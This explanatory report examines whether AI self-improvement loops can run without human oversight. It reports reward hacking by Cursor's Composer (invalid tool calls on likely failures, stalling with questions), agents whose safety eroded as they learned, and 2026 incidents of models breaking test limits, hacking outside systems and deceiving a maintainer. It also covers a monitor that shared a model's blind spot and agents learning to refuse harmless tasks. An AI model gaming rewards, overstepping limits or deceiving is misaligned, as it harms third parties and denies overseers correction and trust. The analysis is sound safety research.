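Some products change too quickly for a three-day test. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains some of its models on how customers respond to them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes this process for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

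In a simplified version of its training, Tab earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. The new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

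Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. A training program then adjusts the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good.

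In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and delays by 10.3 percent. These are modest improvements on measures that matter to users, but they provide little information about rare or hidden faults, such as a security hole in code that users kept.

Jackson and colleagues also found two cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call. In one case, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example would not be penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

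The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the quality of Composer's edits, so the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing, and without a correction its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

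Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when a model doesn't do its job. The argument is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which annoy users, but less convincing for sycophancy, which the GPT-4o users seemed to enjoy, or for faults that users can't see.

A five-hour cycle also leaves little time to gather evidence. On the service with 10 million requests a day, a 1 percent release would give each version about 21,000 requests before the next one arrived. Even if none of them failed, the company could conclude only that the failure rate was below roughly 1 in 7,000, which would still allow up to about 1,400 failures a day across the whole service. Releasing each version to everyone would provide a hundred times as many trials but expose every user to any fault. Since each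 version differs only slightly from the last, the company could instead count evidence from earlier versions, but it would have to assume that the latest change introduced no new fault, which the test is supposed to establish.

Tab gets so much traffic that collecting enough requests is less of a problem. One percent of its traffic for two hours is about 330,000 requests, enough to support a rate under 1 in 100,000. Its mistakes also do little harm, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. Composer's actions can do more damage, and some of their results take longer to appear. Users now usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often. A version replaced after five hours might then be gone before users had judged much of its work.

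At that pace a person could approve up to 34 versions a week, but would have to rely mostly on test scores. It's unclear from Cursor's account whether anyone approves each version. Its staff chose the rewards and tests, and fixed the training when the model exploited it.

Other developers can build similar loops. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation for the open-source training system RLinf, describes software that collects user feedback, retrains a model and returns the new weights to the live service automatically. The document suggests starting with users who have agreed to try new models.

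Some of the systems that Niu and colleagues review update their weights or memory while they are answering, so there is no finished new version to test before release. A developer can test the rule that makes the updates and limit what it can change, but can't check every state the system might reach. A person would then have to approve the rule in advance, much as some medical regulators approve planned changes to a device.

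### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback works well when a fault is obvious and its effects stay inside the product. OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, which fixed much of the problem, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

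Finding a faulty update can take far longer than reversing it. Claude Code's problems came from three changes that affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline in quality. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through staff use or tests. It had made one of the changes deliberately, having Claude think less by default to shorten users' waits. Anthropic reversed that change after 34 days, once users had made clear that they preferred better answers.

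Restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the new one did. If a faulty bug-fixing agent has deleted a customer's records, the customer needs a backup. If the agent has posted private data on a public site, the company can change any exposed passwords but can't recall copies of the other data. People who made impulsive decisions on GPT-4o's encouragement also had to live with the results. A company can reduce such harm by requiring approval for irreversible actions or delaying them so that there is time to cancel.

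Later models can also inherit a fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. The main cause was that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of the word "goblin".

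The habit spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data used to train GPT-5.5. Some training data consists of earlier models' answers, so a new model can learn an older one's habits. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the new model to avoid mentioning goblins.

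The faster a system retrains, the more versions can inherit a fault before anyone notices. A system that produced a version every five hours would produce 72 in 15 days, which is how long the Claude Code bug lasted. Going back to the last clean version would discard every improvement since, and retraining from there would require knowing which data the faulty versions had influenced. OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but no keyword identifies a habit such as agreeing too readily with the user, so a developer would need a record of which model produced each training example.

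## Why is it considered dangerous to take people out of the process?

People noticed Composer's needless questions and ChatGPT's goblins, which automatic checks had missed. Critics of full autonomy argue that an improvement loop without people would be dangerous. Their five main arguments concern whether anyone should build such a loop, and none shows that it is impossible.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
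|---|---|---|
| Gamed tests | A loop without people keeps whatever raises its score. No score measures everything people want. | The loop will keep some changes that people would have rejected. |
| Accumulated faults | Each generation has a small chance of losing a property people want. The next generation starts from the result. | Over enough generations, the system will probably lose the property. |
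| No proof | Nobody can read a learned system's aims from its weights. Tests cover only some situations. | Nobody can guarantee that its aims will survive a rewrite. |
| Shared blind spots | A system that judges its successor misses faults it can't recognise. The successor then judges the next version. | Those faults get through every round. |
| Speed | An automatic loop can release changes faster than people notice harm. Some harm is permanent. | People may be unable to stop the harm in time. |

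Each argument for keeping a person in the loop must also show why a person is needed, because a better automatic check might do the same job. A person who approves every release by glancing at its test scores adds little to the tests.

### Scores that stand in for aims

Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". The substitution can fail even when nobody tampers with the signal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven leading models a memory of past interactions and the feedback on each. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the memory favoured a shortcut that had pleased people before but was wrong for the new request. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing.

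The models took the harmful shortcut in 72 percent of cases on average, and never without the memory. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the figure measures how easily a misleading record sways a model, not how often such a record arises. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the memory built up by itself. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety dropped sharply.

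The share of accepted changes that game the test can grow as a system matures. Suppose an agent tries 200 changes, of which 10 are real improvements and 1 games the test. If the test passes 8 of the 10, along with the one that games it, then one in nine accepted changes is useless or harmful. Once the easy improvements have run out, perhaps only 2 changes in 200 are real. The test then passes 1.6 of those on average, so nearly four in ten accepted changes game it, even though the agent does so no more often than before.

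Developers can reply that tests improve too. AIDE²'s final agent hacked its rewards less often than its starting agent did. When Shao and colleagues told their models to treat memories as references rather than rules, the rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 72 to 51 percent. People can also be misled by a score, as when OpenAI's staff approved the sycophantic GPT-4o because users seemed to like it.

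Unlike a fixed test, a person can reject a change for a reason nobody thought of in advance. Cursor's staff did this when they corrected Composer's reward. This only works if the person looks at what the system does as well as how it scores.

### Small faults over many generations

Suppose each new generation has a chance p of losing some wanted property, such as refusing to write malware, and that a lost property never returns. The chance that the system still has the property after n generations is

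(1 − p)ⁿ

If each generation of a self-improving system has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If human reviewers catch nine faults in ten and send those versions back, the chance of a fault getting through falls to 0.1 percent per generation, and the chance of 100 generations without one rises to about 90 percent.

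| Generations | No review (p = 1%) | Review catches nine in ten (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% |

Review makes the loss take ten times as long but doesn't prevent it. How much this matters depends on how quickly generations pass. A model that retrains every five hours, as Composer can, goes through 100 generations in three weeks. A company that trains two successors a year would need 50 years, but each successor changes far more than a five-hour update does, so p is probably higher for each one.

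The formula assumes that every generation carries the same risk, independently of the others. A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose a training method is either perfectly safe or has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss in each generation, and nobody knows which. If both are equally likely, the average risk is still 1 percent, but the chance of keeping the property for 100 generations rises to 57 percent. A long record without losses would also be good evidence that the method was safe.

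Selection can remove an agent's willingness to refuse tasks, because an agent that never refuses may complete more of them and score higher. Suppose the self-improvement loop tries 50 variants per generation, each with a 1 percent chance of losing this willingness, and any variant that loses it is always selected. The chance that the willingness survives is then 61 percent after one generation and less than 1 percent after ten.

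The review may also weaken, which could happen if the self-improvement loop also produces the reviewer. If the reviewer catches nine in ten faults for 50 generations but only half for the next 50, the chance of keeping the property through all 100 is 74 percent, compared with 90 percent if it catches nine in ten throughout.

A developer might be able to restore a lost property, so the assumption that it never returns is the easiest to dispute. Suppose each generation has a 1 percent chance of losing the property, and outside tests give the developer a 10 percent chance in each generation of finding and repairing a loss. In the long run, the system will have the property in 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91 percent, of generations. That is much better than losing it permanently, but the system still lacks the property in one generation out of eleven, and a repair doesn't undo what the faulty versions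 did.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

No one has measured p for a long line of successor models, but researchers have measured what happens to agents that learn from their own experience, mostly by changing their memory, tools or instructions. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when this learning leads to unintended harm.

In one test, a coding agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing and added them to its memory. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent, although its weights had not changed. Telling it to treat the memories as references raised the rate to 66.9 percent.

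In another test, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to improve its coding. The best arrangement made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. This harmless-looking change lowered the agent's refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to select detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

Models that trained on tasks they had written for themselves also became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The refund agent's safety collapsed after one event, but theirs declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate.

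In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more harmful requests than before on all three benchmarks. On a web browsing test, for example, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17 to 23 percent. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the lessons themselves caused the increase, because saved lessons also make the agent's prompts longer.

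In a second run, where the agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o reached 51 percent. When the researchers replaced its lessons with the same amount of extra instruction text, the rate was 38 percent, close to its starting level, so the increase came from the content of the lessons rather than their length. The lessons described how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop, which made the agents more likely to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless tasks.

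*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-improving agent with a twin that did the same tasks but couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Learning raised the share of later tasks they completed from 36 to 47 percent, but it also produced bad habits. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that hid private details only if someone asked it to.

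Across every version of a safety test that the researchers tried, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and their twins failed 833 (24 percent). In 242 cases only the twin failed, so learning sometimes made an agent safer. The overall gap may still be too wide, because the researchers were searching for tests that the twin would pass and the self-improving agent would fail. For the same reason, the results on the 720 safety tests are misleading, with 316 failures for the self-improving agents and none for the twins.

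*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether harmful behavior persists after an agent learns it. Agents worked through nine harmful and nine harmless tasks, saving reusable procedures as they went. The researchers then erased everything except those procedures and gave the agents three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures, and 15 went on to do harm in the new tasks. An attacker supplied the harmful tasks, so the study doesn't test whether ordinary work makes an agent unsafe.

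By October 2026 there was enough of this research to survey. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) catalogues benchmarks, attacks and defences by the part of the agent they affect. The evidence makes the first premise of the accumulation argument believable but doesn't fit the simple formula well. In the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most of the decline came early, followed by a levelling off, although longer runs of more than 800 steps showed further decline. A quick drop is easier to catch than a slow one if someone tests the agent soon after it starts learning.

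Automatic checks also recovered much of the lost safety. Mao and colleagues built one that inspects a procedure whenever the agent saves or retrieves it. On one agent, it cut harm in the new tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. A monitor that Das and colleagues trained to read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool, where the reasoning could look harmless. People designed these checks but didn't need to read each change, so the results support checks that the agent doesn't control more than they support human approval of every update.

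### Can anyone prove that a system will keep its aims?

A proof would answer the accumulation argument completely, since p would be zero. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to supply such a proof for every rewrite. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described a difficulty for agents that rely on proof in this way, which they called the Löbian obstacle after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It arises in six steps.

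1. An agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check its actions one by one. It needs a general argument: the successor will do only what it has proved safe, so whatever it does will be safe.
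4. This argument assumes that anything the axioms prove is true. The agent has to prove that assumption from the same axioms.
5. Löb's theorem blocks this. Write □X for "the axioms prove X". If the axioms prove □X → X, meaning "if X has a proof, then X is true", they also prove X itself.
6. An agent that could prove the assumption for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "deleting the customer's records is safe". Its proofs would be worthless.

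An agent with consistent axioms therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But then each generation could prove less than the one before.

The working systems described so far don't face this obstacle, because they accept changes that do well in tests. Concluding from 1,000 trials that a successor is probably safe doesn't require a developer to assume that everything provable is true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some first positive results for such agents.

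In the simplest case, an agent chooses its actions for every possible situation at once to get the best expected result, and that result depends only on what the agent does, not on how it computes its choices. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, an equally good plan then exists with the same outward behaviour and no rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because no real agent can plan for everything in advance. To get a result for an agent that decides case by case, they had to assume that it already judges its own decisions well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Both results also allow an agent that is indifferent to a rewrite to make it anyway. And they cover only changes that an agent chooses, while the agents in the misevolution studies became less safe without choosing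 to.

Language models pose a more basic problem than Löb's theorem does. Nobody has written down their aims in a form that a proof could refer to, and developers can only infer those aims from the models' behavior. This is a good reason to distrust any promise that a self-improving system will stay safe.

The lack of proof about an AI system's intentions is a weaker reason to require human approval, because the person who approves a release has no proof either and usually sees the same test results as everyone else. Companies also hire engineers without proof of their intentions, and manage the risk by limiting what each one can do alone. The lack of proof supports similar limits on AI systems, and having someone outside the loop who can stop the system when the tests turn out to have been wrong.

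### Models that exceeded their instructions

These arguments would matter less if models reliably stayed within their instructions. In 2026 several leading models didn't.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the models to hide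 their actions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported a separate case in July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible within its limits. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions.

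GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September for deception and overstepping its tasks, is a milder case because the company's own tests caught the problem before release.

These incidents show that a capable model may break the limits set on it to finish a difficult task, and raising a score can be such a task. None of the models was changing itself or building a successor at the time, so the incidents aren't examples of self-improvement failing. But models of the same kind already write code and run experiments inside the companies that make them, and it is reasonable to infer that similar behaviour could appear there.

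We can't tell from these incidents how often a model would act this way when given the opportunity. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. But most of those records showed no sign of internet access and so offered no such opportunity, which means seven runs in 481 million isn't a failure rate. AISI's 10 runs in 122 isn't a general rate either, because the conditions were so permissive.

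The evidence is mixed on whether faults build up from one model to the next. Astra was worse than its predecessors in the respects that OpenAI described, but Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5. In a simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one. Successors can evidently become safer when people work on the problem, but Anthropic's tests before release had not detected the problem in Mythos 5.

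### A judge with the same blind spots

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind of monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught all of them except the one involving Mythos 5. It missed that one because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing around it was real, so the monitor made the same mistake as the system it was judging. In a closed loop, that mistake would count as a pass, and the system that made it could help judge the next version.

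Researchers who build self-correcting systems have moved away from relying on the systems to judge their own work. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system in their survey uses some outside signal, such as the result of running the code. They call the change a "retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

However, a blind spot may come from the situation rather than the model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A copy that doesn't have to finish the task may therefore be a better judge than the copy doing it, even though their weights are identical.

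A model from another company may be an even better judge. Mao and colleagues asked three people to label 450 of their agents' runs and compared the labels with those of Grok 4.5, which had not powered any of the agents. Grok agreed with the majority of the people 93.6 percent of the time, and any two of the people agreed with each other 93.8 percent of the time. On that evidence, an independent model can replace a human judge for routine decisions about harm that people know how to recognise.

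The judge's rate of agreement with people is weaker evidence about rare faults. If a serious fault appeared in one run out of a hundred and the judge missed it every time, the rate would fall by only one percentage point. Leading models also learn from much of the same text, so a second company's model may share some of the first model's faults. People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to come from the same training data. They can provide an independent check without judging everything, by reviewing a random sample and every case on which two models disagree.

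### When changes outrun people

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune, that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works "much, much more quickly than the humans do." A developer might then release several new versions before anyone understood what the first had done.

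The 2026 incidents, like Claude Code's faults, seem to have taken much longer to notice than to stop. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and a security alert came on 28 July. The institute then ended all the test runs within about an hour. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. An AI search of about 141,000 records had missed it, and it came to light while the company was collecting records for an outside evaluator.

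Suppose a faulty update causes 100 harmful events a day, and people take three days to notice it and another hour to stop it. About 300 harmful events will happen before anyone notices, and about 4 more during the hour it takes to stop the update. An instant off-switch would prevent only those 4, while noticing in half the time would prevent about 150.

More automation could help, because noticing problems is the slow part. No person could read everything that thousands of agents do, let alone react within seconds. AISI is introducing monitors that watch each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It also found that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

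A compulsory wait between releases would also allow time for harm to appear, whether or not a person approved the release at the end. Software can enforce the wait as long as the improving system can't change the rule. People still have to decide how long the wait should be and which actions are prohibited. They are also the last defence when the automatic ones fail. AISI noted that the margin between failure and success was small in several cases, and that the outcome depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier.

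### Could automated research make AI safer?

The opposing case starts from the fact that the safety methods people have developed so far are not good enough. Anthropic's June essay describes what might happen if AI systems built their own successors. The models might be well-behaved and skilled enough to discover safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. Or today's rare faults might compound until people lost control. The essay adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which was happening.

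Some evidence supports the hopeful view. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents far outperformed two researchers, though the result transferred poorly to larger models. Anthropic has also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training makes it less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. Agents could design and test many such exercises. If the exercises made each generation less likely to lose a wanted property, or quicker to regain one, the accumulation argument would weaken with every round.

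There is less evidence that models would halt a process that was going wrong. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. That model needed a working way to stop, which is easy to provide. But a system that halts too readily also causes problems. Zhao and colleagues, for example, saw agents learn to refuse harmless tasks.

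Automated safety research keeps most of its benefit even if people still review the results before release. Suppose a safety improvement takes people 20 days to develop and 2 days to review, for a total of 22 days. If AI cuts development to 2 days and people still review the result, the total falls to 4 days. Removing the review would save only 2 more. But if development later takes a few hours, the review will account for nearly all the time, and the case for dropping it will look much stronger. Delay can also reduce safety, since users remain exposed to a known fault while its repair waits for approval.

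Whether a review is worth that delay depends on how likely a release is to go badly wrong (q), how often the reviewer would catch it (d) and how much loss that would prevent (L). If the review costs C, it pays for itself when

q × d × L > C

If one in 1,000 of the bug-fixing agent's updates would cause $5 million of damage, a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones saves an average of $2,500 per update, which justifies a $2,000 review. A reviewer who has too many updates to read and catches one in ten saves only $500, so the company would do better to spend the money on tests. For a successor model that could cause permanent harm on a large scale, L is so great that even a weak review is worth having, and a good one is worth a long delay.

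## Will developers keep people in charge?

A release that could do permanent harm deserves a careful review, but a company may still skip the review. Fortune quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calling full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", and he thinks companies are heading for it anyway.

Each of the three claims behind the prediction that full autonomy is unlikely needs its own evidence.

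| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot be done | A step that AI keeps failing at, whatever the budget | One system that runs the whole loop |
| It should not be done | Expected harm that outweighs the benefit | Good evidence that loops without people are at least as safe |
| It will not be done | Developers who give up an advantage to keep people in charge, or rules that make them | One developer that removes the last human approval |

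The five safety arguments support only the claim that full autonomy should not be built. They make it less likely only if developers act on them, and every developer capable of building it would have to hold back to prevent it. If five companies could build it and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Real companies watch each other, so if one went ahead, the others would be more likely to follow. An agreement they could all verify would make each more likely to wait.

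AI systems already seem able to build small models with little human help. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch, which it did from that single instruction. When asked to improve the model, the system tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, so whether AI can build a better successor without help remains an open question.

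### Reasons to expect restraint

Developers might make faster progress if they keep people involved. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI to do research with people rather than on its own. They want benchmarks for every part of that collaboration, from choosing problems to analysing errors, because models tend to improve at whatever developers measure and train them to do. They think that progress depends on rare shifts that combine new data with new methods, and that people and AI will find these shifts sooner together because they have different strengths. People can also correct a system whose goal leaves out human needs.

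Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once people no longer speed up the research, their argument about speed will no longer apply, and only the safety argument for including people will remain. They also expect successful collaboration to end in a system that can improve itself.

Some companies have put human control into their own rules. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Accepting shutdown makes a model safer only if someone is watching it closely enough to shut it down. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

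Many people inside the companies want a way to slow down. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All worked at companies building leading models, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they are asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

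In September Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These statements are evidence that leading developers take the danger seriously, but slowing the self-improvement loop wouldn't necessarily keep it under human supervision.

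Companies' actions are better evidence than the documents they have signed. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week. But experiments on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing, so OpenAI held back one model without much reducing its total computing for experiments.

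Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

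*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of waiting before using each new AI model for research. In the forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI speeds up research.

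Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits would add at most 84 days, even if all other research stopped during each one. The wait does show that a company will accept a small delay for safety when no law requires it.

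### What the companies plan

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI says it has met the first goal and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, an intern works on tasks that people define, while the researcher would set its own research questions.

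OpenAI says its automated researcher will work under human supervision. It also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. One of its reasons for continuing is that an automated researcher could also work on safety. Conitzer objects that if people hand over all safety work, building the automated safety researcher will be the last safety work they do, and they will have to get it right without its help.

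Anthropic gives no target date for agents that build and train new models. It thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. It also thinks models could plausibly later build their own successors, while people mostly shift to overseeing and checking the work.

Neither company says it plans to remove people altogether, but Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the plans will have much the same effect. This is because there aren't enough people to watch all the agents the companies hope to run, so staff will depend on AI-written reports about work they can't follow. The next report may arrive before they finish the last one. Piper quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret".

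OpenAI's figures show how quickly researchers could run out of time to check agents' work. At August's rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. At 100 agent-workdays per human workday, the researcher would have nine seconds. AI could summarise the work, but the researcher would then have to trust the summary.

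A person who has time to review a decision may still not exercise judgement. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers may find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system's assessment that its successor is safe. A company could avoid full autonomy, as this report defines it, by having a person sign off on every release, even if the system made all the real decisions.

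### Why one company may not hold back alone

Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would accomplish much less, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider discussion that is missing. A useful pause would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and prove that they had. This is hard to arrange because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The argument suits a company that wants to continue development, though it may still be correct.

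Conitzer uses game theory to find when competition would push companies into a loop they consider dangerous. Suppose that either of two companies would gain 1 by starting the loop but cause expected damage of D to both. If both start it, the damage might double, or it might stay the same because the danger either exists or doesn't. The table shows the result for one company in each case.

| | Damage doubles, D = 0.75 | Damage stays the same, D = 1.5 |
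|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company starts | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival starts | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Both start | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the damage doubles and D is 0.75, each company does better by starting, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever D is between 0.5 and 1. If D is below 0.5, both companies gain from starting. If it is above 1, even a selfish company should hold back.

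When the damage stays the same and D is 1.5, the best choice depends on the rival. A company should hold back if its rival does, and start if its rival starts, since the damage will happen anyway. Let p be the chance that the rival starts. Starting gives 1 − D, and holding back gives −pD on average, so starting is better when

p > 1 − 1/D

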